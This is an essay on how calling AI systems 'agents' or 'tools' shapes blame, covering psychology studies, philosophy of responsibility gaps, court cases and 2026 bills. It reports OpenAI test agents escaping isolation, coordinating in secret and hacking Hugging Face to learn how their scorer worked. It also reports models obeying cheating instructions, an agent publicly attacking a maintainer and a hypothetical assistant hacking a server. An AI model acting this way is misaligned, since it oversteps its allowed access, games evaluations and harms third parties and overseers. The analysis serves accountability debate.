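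The larger problem is that the stories differed in what the software did as well as in what it was called. The agent story described software acting independently, and it is reasonable to give an artist less credit if the software did more of the work. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) reports a 2025 study by Formosa and colleagues that supports this explanation. People held creators less responsible when the creators had more help, and this did not depend entirely on whether the helper was a human or an AI. Epstein and colleagues left it to later researchers to separate the effects of behaviour and language. A cleaner experiment would tell all participants that a program ran a command that deleted a company's records, and vary only whether the program was called an agent or a tool.

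Other experiments have varied the machine rather than what it is called. Epstein and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Gill, whose participants found it more permissible for a self-driving car to harm a pedestrian than for a human driver to do so, because they held the car responsible. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* found no similar reduction in blame for AI users. It asked 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore to judge someone who had produced good or harmful text with a standard language model, with a model trained on that person's own writing, or with no AI. Participants generally gave more credit to users of the personalised model, but the type of model mostly made no difference to blame. British participants blamed people more for harmful text if they had used either model, perhaps because they thought using one was careless.

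### What people ask machines to do

A deployer might also feel less responsible before anything has gone wrong, and so give instructions she would be ashamed to carry out herself. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this with a game in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Each participant saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported. Everybody saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and reporting all sixes earned 60.

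The researchers assigned 597 people to one of four ways of reporting.

| How the participant reported | What counted as honest | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Reporting every roll correctly | About 95% |
| By writing a rule for each number | Telling the machine to report each number unchanged | About 75% |
| By choosing training data | Choosing examples in which every report matched the roll | About 50% |
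| By setting a goal on a dial | Choosing "maximize accuracy" | About 15% |

A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, produced almost the same figures among those who did.

The last figure needs some care because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who turned it at random would have been "honest" about 14% of the time. But the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues measured the size of the reported rolls instead of using these categories. They also held when the researchers relabelled the ends of the dial to say how far the machine should prioritise profit.

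Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to how explicit participants had to be about cheating. Someone writing rules has to tell the machine to report a six when the die shows a one, which is hard to distinguish from lying, while someone turning a dial towards profit can let the machine produce the lie without spelling it out. People normally give AI agents goals too, so a manager who tells one to increase sales by Friday can also avoid asking how it will do so.

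None of this is evidence about the effect of the word "agent". All the participants who delegated did so to machines, and the experiment varied how they could give instructions. The dial would be just as vague if it were called a tool. The experiment also measured what principals asked for, not how much other people blamed them.

In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary English for both human and machine agents. They said that about a quarter of their instructions called for some cheating, and there was no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more often than humans. In a fourth study, about declaring income for a tax that went to the Red Cross, principals wanted machines to declare slightly less of the income than humans, on average 82.9% compared with 85.0%.

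The human and machine agents differed much more. In the die game, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. About half of the human agents refused, although obeying would have earned them money. These models are old, so the figures may not describe current ones. The models also cheated less when the researchers added an explicit ban to the end of the instructions. Still, the results suggest that when a machine that can't be blamed cheats on a principal's orders, only the principal has done wrong. A person who followed the same orders would also have done wrong, because they could have refused.

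### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers have argued that a machine can cause harm for which no one is to blame, whatever people call the machine. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias observed that people traditionally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. He argued that if the machine learns, neither can predict its behaviour even in principle, so neither can fairly be blamed. Society must then either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which no person seems fairly answerable.

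In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) describes a case where a gap in responsibility would be hard to tolerate. An autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would be tried for a war crime. Sparrow considers trying the programmers, the officer who ordered the aircraft's use, or the aircraft itself, and rejects all three. He argues that when an agent's actions come from its own ends, nobody else can be responsible for them, which rules out the programmers and the officer to the extent that the aircraft is autonomous. He rules out the aircraft because, as Sparrow and Flenady (2025) put it in *The Testimony Gap*, a responsible party must be something that could conceivably feel remorse and suffer punishment, and it is unclear what it would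 mean for something that looked like a filing cabinet to feel remorse.

Sparrow concludes that it would be wrong to use such weapons, because a just war requires that somebody can answer for each death. He starts from a claim that a company might use as an excuse, that the machine acted on its own, but his conclusion gives the people who would deploy it a stricter duty instead of excusing them.

His principle about autonomous agents is too strong, though. Suppose a security firm hires a night guard it knows has started fires, and he burns down the warehouse. The guard acted for his own ends, but the firm is also to blame, even though it couldn't have predicted when or where he would start the fire.

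Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, use this kind of indirect blame to argue that there are no responsibility gaps. We can blame someone for harm he did while drunk, even if he had no control at the time, because he had control while he was sober. In the same way, a company that had read about AI agents deleting databases and still gave one permission to delete its own would be indirectly to blame for the loss. If nobody could reasonably have known of the danger, the loss was an accident for which nobody is to blame, so there is still no responsibility gap. They think the real problem is a control gap, in which a system has the power to cause harm but cannot respond to moral reasons. The coding assistant can destroy the records but cannot weigh what the loss would mean to anyone, and the people behind it have a duty to close that gap by supervising it or making it safer.

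Llorca Albareda, in *Uncovering the Gap* (2025), argues that the responsibility gap reduces to one of two older problems. One is the problem of many hands, which AIhub credits to Dennis Thompson. In a complex organisation, responsibility can spread across so many people that no individual seems accountable for the result. For example, the firm that built the coding assistant might have left out a confirmation step, the company might have given it power to delete, and the developer might not have made a backup. Each party could have prevented the loss, so each can truthfully say that the others could have too. The same problem can arise without software, such as when a ferry sinks because several people each neglected a precaution. The other possibility is to treat the whole group as a responsible agent, as List and Pettit do with companies.

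This reduction can't cover every case. If a programmer built, trained and ran a system alone and still couldn't predict what it would do, the difficulty wouldn't come from the number of people involved. But she would know that she couldn't predict it, and she could be blamed for running it anyway. Together, the two replies leave little of Matthias's gap in cases where somebody knowingly uses a system. They don't remove Vallor and Vierkant's worry that the people behind software are out of reach of those it harms, because that worry doesn't depend on anyone's ability to predict what the software will do.

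### Who broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran them as separate agents, which it meant to keep isolated from the internet and from each other. The agents found ways to communicate, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed to be looking mainly for information about how the test's automatic scorer worked.

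Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before it knew who was behind it, and attributed it to "an autonomous AI agent". By then it had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement. On 21 July OpenAI announced that the models were its own. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the chief executive of Hugging Face then said he believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. Hugging Face could name only the agent until the principal was known, and its chief executive then discussed OpenAI's intentions rather than the program's.

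OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the harm to the models, which "circumvented controls" and took actions "that no human directed", while OpenAI mostly appears as the party making repairs. But it also admits that OpenAI had run the models with weaker safeguards than it uses for its public products, and that its monitoring of the models' written reasoning didn't cover these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. One of its teams had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. Agent language therefore did not stop OpenAI from describing its own failures, though it does so only after the first paragraph.

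METR also makes the agents the subject of its sentences, writing that they "coordinated a multi-day hack". It had agreed to study how the agents behaved and reasoned, but not OpenAI's own investigation or its plans for preventing a repeat, so METR's choice of subject is not a judgment of the company. METR has since called for investigations into the root causes of such incidents, and The Decoder reports that it wants investigators to be able to interview staff and search training data.

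Journalists working from the same documents described the attack differently. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) made the company the subject, reporting that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), published the same day, had "rogue AI attack" in its headline and a photo caption about agents that had escaped OpenAI's control. In July, Fortune (2026) had reported that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". The records released in August make that hard to believe, at least in the ordinary sense of "know". One agent's written reasoning described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" before the agent carried on, and METR found other agents that joined after recognising that the attack was outside their task.

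Eryk Salvaggio argues in Cybernetic Forests' *The System From Nowhere* that "went rogue" leaves out the people who made the attack possible. By his account, OpenAI trained a model to find exploits, removed its security restrictions, tested it on a machine with a live network connection, and then acted surprised. He is right about the reduced safeguards, which OpenAI admits, but his point about the network is too simple. OpenAI had turned off direct internet access for the agents but let them use an internal service for installing software, and that service was connected to the internet. Somebody still made that decision, and it proved to be a bad one, but it was a different mistake from giving the agents direct internet access.

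Calling a system "rogue" probably does more to excuse people than calling it an "agent". "Rogue" suggests that the system broke away from somebody who was in control. "Agent" alone doesn't imply this, especially with an owner's name in front of it. In "the neighbour's dog bit the postman", the dog is the subject, but nobody concludes that the neighbour is blameless, because people expect owners to answer for their dogs. Readers who expect the same of AI companies can understand "OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face" in the same way. The coverage shows how freely writers can choose their description of an event, but not how any of these descriptions affected readers.

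Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a programming library called Matplotlib, rejected some code from an AI agent, which then published an article attacking him. The person responsible for the agent told him anonymously that it had acted on its own with little oversight. Adam Schiavi, a doctor, calls this kind of excuse "responsibility laundering" in Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*. Calling the program a tool instead of an agent would not have told Shambaugh whom to hold responsible. Schiavi accepts the word "agent" but wants every AI agent that acts in public to have a publicly named person who authorised its powers, can switch it off, and answers for it even when it exceeds those powers.

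### Why "tool" can mislead too

Many philosophers prefer the word "tool" because it keeps attention on the people responsible. Sparrow and Flenady quote Carissa Véliz, who wrote in 2021 that algorithms are "nothing but tools" and that moral agents are fully responsible for the tools they create and use. They also quote Joanna Bryson's view that damage done with a tool is ordinarily the operator's fault, unless the manufacturer made it badly.

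This works well for a hammer, which goes where its user swings it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks point out that a fully autonomous machine has no such operator. It has what they call enablers, such as designers, manufacturers and regulators, who make its actions possible without directing them. The coding assistant falls between the two. The developer told it to fix the build, but she didn't choose the command that deleted the database and may not have known that the assistant could run it. Insisting that the assistant was only a tool makes it easy to conclude that she deleted the records herself. Her mistake may have been to give the assistant too much access, or to trust a product whose maker had told her it would ask first. A fair employer would treat these faults differently.

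The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person who absorbs blame for an automated system's failure a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Epstein and colleagues give the example of a passenger who shouts at an airline's kiosk attendant about a cancelled flight. Their experiment suggests that calling an AI system a "tool" could have a similar effect. Participants who read about a tool held the artist more responsible, and the technologist less, than those who read about an agent, so each description favoured one of them.

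People can also be responsible for a result without foreseeing each step. Participants who turned Köbis and colleagues' dial to full profit didn't know which rolls the machine would misreport, but they had asked it to pursue profit. Someone who prefers to call software a "tool" can accept this and say that the word was only ever about who answers for the result. But someone who calls the coding assistant an agent can make the same claim about accountability.

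Calling an AI system a "tool" is least helpful when someone is trying to find out what went wrong. Some of the OpenAI agents that found the message board refused to take part in the attack, and one called it "clearly unethical" in its reasoning. Others joined in, and no employee had decided which agents would refuse. The agents that persisted often already had the answer they needed, but they wrongly believed the scorer would reject it because they had obtained it by cheating. An account that mentioned only the people and their equipment would leave this out, although it explains why the attack went on for days.

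Looking at the agents' reasons does not have to distract from the people in charge either. According to OpenAI, 93% of the test problems that agents discussed on the message board during the incident came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and the agents rarely gave up even when a problem looked impossible. This explains the agents' behavior by what they were trying to do, and it also raises the question of why OpenAI's staff ran them on those problems without a safe way to stop.

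## How courts, legislators and regulators use the word

American law has called some software an "agent" since 1999 without making the software responsible for anything. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to a message without human review. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that such a program can commit its user to a contract that no human has read.

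In their official comments, the Act's drafters describe an electronic agent as a tool and say that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. They also thought programs might one day learn from experience and act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly.

The definition seems broad enough to include a thermostat, which switches on a heater without human review. This is harmless, because the Act concerns only transactions and a thermostat doesn't make any. Whether a legal definition is too broad depends on how the law affects the things it covers.

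Judges can also settle a dispute about a program by asking what its programmer had in mind. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* describes *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case in which a trading program made cryptocurrency deals at 250 times the market rate after a fault. The exchange cancelled the deals, claiming they were a mistake, but lost after the court considered what the programmer had known and intended when he wrote the program. This approach worked because the program followed fixed rules. If a language model agreed to pay 250 times the usual price for a chair, its developers would probably have had no intentions about buying chairs for a court to consider.

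### Air Canada's chatbot

In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because a relative has died. The chatbot's answer was that he could book at full price and claim the discount within 90 days. This was wrong, and the airline refused to pay. Moffatt took the dispute to a small claims tribunal in British Columbia, which decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in his favour in 2024.

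The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

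Calling the chatbot an agent would not have helped Air Canada. If an employee had given Moffatt the same answer, the airline would normally have been liable because the employee was its agent. If the chatbot was a tool, the airline had given the answer itself. To avoid liability, Air Canada needed the chatbot to be a legal person that wasn't speaking for the airline, and it had no evidence of that. The tribunal could therefore decide the case without defining "agent".

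In commentary on Mondaq, the law firm Jones Walker cautions that the decision doesn't bind American courts and arose from a simple consumer dispute. The chatbot also did the job Air Canada had given it, though badly, so the case doesn't show how a tribunal would rule if a program did something other than its assigned job.

### Workday as the alleged agent

In *Mobley v. Workday*, an American court had to consider whether a company, rather than an AI system, could be an agent. Derek Mobley says that he applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. He once applied at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. He claims that the software discriminates by race, age and disability.

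Federal laws against discrimination at work apply to employers and their agents. When Derek Mobley, a job applicant, sued Workday over its screening software, Workday replied that it only sold software. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley to pursue the claim that Workday was the employers' agent, because he had alleged that employers let it reject some applicants and put others forward, a task they traditionally do themselves. She said that a spreadsheet's maker is not the agent of an employer who uses it to sort applicants, because the employer still makes the decision. Nor is a company an agent if its software applies the employer's own criteria by rote.

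The software's capabilities therefore mattered to the ruling only as evidence about the relationship between two companies. Lawyers don't always distinguish the company from its software. In an article on Mondaq, the firm Frankfurt Kurnit first says that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, and then that Workday's AI tools could function as the employer's agent. A rejected applicant can sue Workday, a company with money, if Workday is the agent, but she gains no additional defendant if the agent is the software.

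In May 2025, Lin let the age claim go ahead on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Her rulings allow Mobley to try to prove his case, but they don't establish that the software discriminated or that Workday was an agent.

### Rules that leave the word out

California's AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed someone from defending a civil case by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

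Suppose the coding assistant deleted records belonging to the company's customers, and the customers sue in California. The company can't defend itself by saying that the assistant did it. As the Jones Walker article points out, though, the statute doesn't make anyone automatically liable, and it preserves other defences. The company could still argue that the firm that built the assistant was more at fault, or that nobody could have foreseen the deletion. Evidence that the assistant did something surprising would be relevant to that last argument, so the company could give the jury much the same account as before, but use it to show that the deletion was unforeseeable.

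Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, is already suing OpenAI under California's computer fraud law and says the company can't avoid responsibility by claiming that an AI did it. According to Dickinson Wright, OpenAI is instead defending itself by pointing to its own conduct, including its published technical report and a model it held back for safety reasons. If it keeps to that defence, AB 316 may make little difference to the case.

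AB 316 applies to "artificial intelligence" and doesn't mention agents. Its definition closely resembles the one in the European Union's AI Act (2024), which covers machine-based systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. These systems may adapt after deployment, but they don't have to.

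The requirement of inference excludes the two-rule thermostat. An introductory passage of the European Act says the definition shouldn't cover systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. A thermostat that learned from data when to heat the house might well be covered, but this would matter little, because most of the Act's duties depend on what a system is for. The Act lists screening job applicants as a high-risk use, which will bring strict duties for the provider that supplies the software and the deployer that uses it. The lawmakers didn't need to decide whether such software pursues a goal, and it may not. If it rates each applicant separately, it resembles AlexNet, which sorted pictures without trying to bring anything about.

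### Hacking without a hacker

The word matters more in criminal law, which usually requires a guilty state of mind. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, according to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026).

Paul Ohm, a law professor, told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the Hugging Face attack would make them read like a criminal indictment that included a confession. An employee who wrote that an attack was "arguably unauthorized" and then went ahead would have supplied evidence of her own knowledge. But one of OpenAI's agents wrote those words, and a court can't convict an agent. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, who used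 to lead a cybersecurity unit at the Department of Justice, told Johnson that he wouldn't look to the current statute for such cases.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who also spoke to Johnson, thinks this defence is becoming harder for companies to use. The first company whose agents broke into somebody's systems could say it hadn't known they might, but he argues that no company can say so after several such incidents. This is a good argument that a company knew of the danger, but a weaker one that it knew about a particular break-in, which is closer to what the statute requires. Knowingly taking a serious risk is usually called recklessness, which is the standard two senators now propose.

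Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes liability for people and companies, although its headline implies that the agents themselves would be liable. A developer could face civil and criminal liability if it failed to build in reasonable safeguards when it knew, or had reason to know, that an AI agent could hack. An operator could face liability for knowingly running an AI agent that "recklessly causes" damage through hacking. The federal and state attorneys general could also go to court to stop either.

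The rule for developers looks workable. A court could examine what a company's tests had shown and what safeguards it had used. OpenAI, for example, was testing its models' ability to exploit software flaws when the attack happened. The rule for operators is less clear, because MeriTalk's summary seems to attribute the recklessness to the AI agent. A court that read the summary literally would have to decide whether a program can be aware of a risk, which is the kind of question Searle and Dennett address. Hawley's own description avoids this problem. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes him as wanting users to be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way", which a court could judge from the user's instructions and the access the user gave the agent.

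Hawley uses the language of both product law and agency law. He told the Senate hearing that AI agents are "a product", and wrote in the same week that corporations should be liable for "the actions of their agents". In September 2025, he and Senator Dick Durbin had introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products, according to his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. Under existing law, the choice of term affects what a plaintiff must prove. Someone suing over a product generally has to show that it was defective or lacked a proper warning. Someone suing a principal has to show that the agent was acting for it, and the agent's training and design may not come up. Hawley can mix the terms in a speech without much risk because his bill states separately what a developer or an operator must have done wrong.

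### Carelessness and the long chain of companies

Most people harmed by software will bring civil claims, in which they often have to prove only carelessness. *Panel* (Keith, 2026) quotes Aaron Rieke, a former official of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, as telling a panel, "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company." A negligence claim requires that the company owed the victim a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and thereby caused the harm. These requirements don't depend on whether the company's software was an agent. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a 2025 case about a chatbot and the death of a 14-year-old, a federal court in Florida let several claims about the product's design proceed without deciding whether the chatbot was conscious or a person.

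A single AI agent may depend on half a dozen companies, which makes accountability difficult to assign. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework for agentic AI. It advises organisations to limit what an agent can reach before they deploy it and to make particular people accountable for it. In May, a working group of lawyers and technologists convened by the authority issued a discussion paper on who should pay when these measures fail.

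The Business Times article, by the chief technology officer of Singapore's government technology agency, retells one of the paper's examples. A woman tells her AI assistant to sign her up at midnight for a class. The assistant needs her data, but the server holding it is down for maintenance, so the assistant hacks the server and leaks other people's personal information. According to its written reasoning, it would normally have checked with her, but she was asleep and the class might fill up.

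The people whose information leaked could try to sue the woman, the company that sold her the assistant, or the company that trained the model. Each could say that it had never heard of the server, and might add that nobody expects booking a class to lead to hacking. But a defendant need only have been able to foresee the general kind of harm, which helps the victims a little. The Hugging Face attack helps them more, because a developer can now hardly claim that hacking by an AI agent is unimaginable. It may still be impossible to prove whether the cause was the instruction, a missing safeguard or something in the model's training, especially for a victim who can't see any of the records.

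One alternative is strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm whether or not it was careless. The Business Times article objects that a company that tests its software thoroughly would owe as much as one that doesn't, and so would stop testing. The two companies would owe the same for the same accident, but the careful one should have fewer accidents. The company that saved $40 a job by having a developer approve destructive commands would save the same amount under strict liability, because it would still pay for its own losses. The objection is stronger when a company has too little money to pay what it owes.

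Companies also try to assign responsibility by contract. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's new terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its system's mistakes. As the Frankfurt Kurnit article notes, such terms don't bind consumers or regulators, who never agreed to them. If the coding assistant destroyed customers' records, the terms might determine whether the company could recover its losses from the builder, but the customers could still sue both.

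### Bills that write a principal into the definition

Some legislators want to make software more like an agent in the representative sense. Venable's *Rogue AI Agents Won't Be Testifying—You Will* (2026) describes legal agency as a fiduciary relationship, in which one party must act in another's interests. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would apply some fiduciary duties to shopping assistants and similar programs. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), he published a draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

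The draft's main term is "custodial user agent". *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) quotes the definition as software that a user has "expressly authorized" to deal with a large online platform on her behalf, in a way that is transparent, documented, limited in scope and revocable. For example, a customer could choose her own agent to shop on Amazon. If she used Amazon's Alexa, Amazon would have to make sure that Alexa served her interests and wasn't a "double agent" for the company.

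Goodman writes that the agents themselves would bear fiduciary duties. In practice, a court could enforce those duties only against a person or company, and the draft defines the providers of these agents separately, as DLA Piper (2026) explains. CyberScoop reports that providers would also have to link each AI agent to the identity of its human operator and let users withdraw permission.

A weakness of the definition is that it covers only well-behaved programs. If a shopping assistant hides some of its purchases, its provider might argue that it isn't acting transparently, so it isn't a custodial user agent and the duties don't apply. Human agents can't escape their duties this way, because a disloyal estate agent is still her client's agent. The drafters could avoid the problem by defining a custodial user agent as a program that a user has authorised, and listing transparency among the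 duties.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler have proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, a year to write standards for finding, verifying, monitoring and controlling AI agents on an organisation's network. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push federal contractors to meet them. NIST had already asked in January 2026 for advice on securing AI agent systems, which it described as able to plan and take autonomous actions that affect real-world systems. In February it started an initiative on standards for AI agents. NIST's description concerns what the software can do and doesn't require it to have an owner.

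Gottheimer compares the bill to a rule that every car must have a licence plate, so that a driver who has been hit can find out who is responsible. "AI agents right now don't have any of that", he says in IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*. A car without a plate is still a car, and in the same way an AI system without an accountable owner can still be an agent. The law should therefore require an accountable owner separately from defining what an agent is.

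### Gervais and Nay on attribution without status

Daniel Gervais, a law professor, and John Nay, a fellow at Stanford's center for legal informatics, have tried to explain in general how the law can respond to what an AI system does without treating it as a person. In their white paper, summarised in the Jones Walker article on Mondaq, they call AI systems "phantom agents" because the systems pursue goals and affect people's rights but can't be legally responsible for anything.

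Gervais and Nay separate three matters that people often confuse. Status is whether something is a legal person, attribution is how the law assigns intent and responsibility for an act, and governance covers liability, regulation and insurance. A company has no mind, yet courts routinely attribute intentions to it based on what its staff knew and did. Gervais and Nay call the AI "the means of attribution, not its target" and argue that courts could likewise treat an AI system's conduct as intentional and attribute it to the people or companies behind it.

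They propose that a court consider five factors before treating the conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. The next table applies these factors to the coding assistant.

| Factor | The coding assistant's deletion of the database |
|---|---|
| Autonomy: the gap between what a person directed and what the system did | Large, since the developer asked only for a working build |
| Goal persistence: whether the system kept going despite obstacles | Yes, since it ran the build again and tried another fix |
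| Reliance: whether its makers designed it to earn trust | Probably, if they told customers that it would ask first |
| Opacity: whether anyone can explain or reconstruct what it did | Partly, from its logs |
| Context: whether the setting was high-risk or the users vulnerable | High-risk, since it could reach the company's only records |

Goal persistence is reasonable evidence that a system did something on purpose, and it resembles the evidence Rosenblueth and colleagues used for their torpedo. Opacity is hardly evidence that a system's behaviour was intentional. It is a better reason for holding the deployer liable, since the deployer chose to use something nobody could explain. The list therefore seems to combine evidence about what the system was doing with reasons for holding somebody responsible, and it doesn't specify whether that should be the developer, deployer or user.

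The comparison with companies is also imperfect. When a court finds that a company intended to deceive its customers, some employees usually knew about the deception, but when an AI agent deceives customers, perhaps nobody knew. That may be acceptable in a civil case, where the company compensates a victim, but it is harder to accept in a criminal case. Just Security explains that to convict someone of helping with a crime, prosecutors must show that she took part deliberately, not just carelessly. If a court could combine the software's apparent intention with the company's ownership of the software, it could convict the company of a crime that no person had chosen to commit. Congress might decide that this is right for powerful AI systems, but it would be creating a new kind of guilt rather than just applying an old doctrine to a new case.

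### The Berkman Klein Center's dogs and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can be held accountable for them, which avoids the question of intention. Farrar (2026) explains in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* that they took the idea from medieval English law, which treated dogs, foxes and wolves differently for practical reasons, not as a moral judgement on the animals.

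| | Someone is accountable | Nobody is clearly accountable |
|---|---|---|
| **Lower risk** | Pomeranian: New York City's business advice chatbot | Fox: an open language model that thousands of developers have copied and altered |
| **Higher risk** | Pit bull: software that ranks emergency patients | Wolf: a network of AI agents that earns money and creates more agents |

Among other errors, a city's chatbot said that employers could lawfully take a share of their workers' tips. The city must correct such mistakes and compensate anyone they harm. A hospital that uses software to rank patients needs closer regulation, but anyone harmed still knows whom to sue.

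This scheme covers the program that pays for its own hosting and has no identifiable operator. It would be classed as a fox while it earned small sums harmlessly, and as a wolf if it became dangerous.

Farrar gives the Hugging Face attack as one version of the wolf scenario, but it doesn't fit very well. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which said so on 21 July, within a week of the attack becoming public. They were closer to pit bulls that had got out of the yard, but for the five days when Hugging Face knew only that an AI agent had attacked it, they would have looked like wolves. OpenAI's disclosure changed only what other people knew about the agents, so a regulator might have to treat a system as a wolf first and look for its owner afterwards.

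The example also shows that control and accountability, which the scheme tends to combine, are separate. The three authors use "domestication" to mean how well a system responds to the person or company using it. OpenAI's agents had an accountable owner but did not stay within the limits that owner had set. An owner's ability to pay compensation is some help after an attack but doesn't prevent one, so a regulator would need to check for control and accountability separately.

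### What a definition would miss or wrongly include

Legislators who want one definition of "agent" for every law could define it as software that pursues goals or as software that acts for an accountable principal. The table shows what each definition would cover.

| System | Goal pursuit | Accountable principal |
|---|---|---|
| Householder's thermostat | Covered | Covered |
| Air Canada's chatbot | Probably not | Covered |
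| Software that rates job applicants | Probably not | Covered |
| Coding assistant | Covered | Covered |
| Program with no identifiable operator | Covered | Not covered |

Whether software pursues goals would be a poor test for deciding who gets compensation. Air Canada's chatbot gave Moffatt a wrong answer, but nothing in the case suggests it was adjusting its behaviour to bring about an outcome. Software that scores applicants one at a time doesn't seem to pursue goals either. If companies were responsible only for software that pursued goals, Moffatt might have lost and Mobley might have no claim, even though how the software worked makes no difference to either man.

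The same definition would be too broad for a law on identifying AI agents. Lawler says hospitals need an inventory of the agents on their networks. If a hospital had to list everything with a goal, it would list thermostats, refrigerators and every pump that keeps a steady pressure, and a program that could copy patients' records would be one entry among thousands. Goodman quotes a narrower definition in common use, which says agentic systems "perceive context, set and update goals, plan, and take action". This excludes the simple thermostat, but a supplier could argue that its program never sets goals because a user always types them in.

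Requiring a principal has the opposite faults. It suits a law about compensation or loyalty, whose purpose is to connect a program with somebody who owes something, but in a safety law it would exempt programs that have no operator. It could also reward companies for hiding their connection to a program, because the program would then appear to be exempt. Since nearly all software has an owner, the requirement would exclude almost nothing else.

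A safety law could instead cover software that can log in to other people's systems, spend money, run code or delete records without a person approving each step. That would include the coding assistant and the program with no operator. It would exclude the thermostat, as well as Air Canada's chatbot, which consumer law already covers. The law could require someone to be accountable for each program it covers. If no operator comes forward, legislators could put the duty on the hosting company, which the program pays and which can switch it off.
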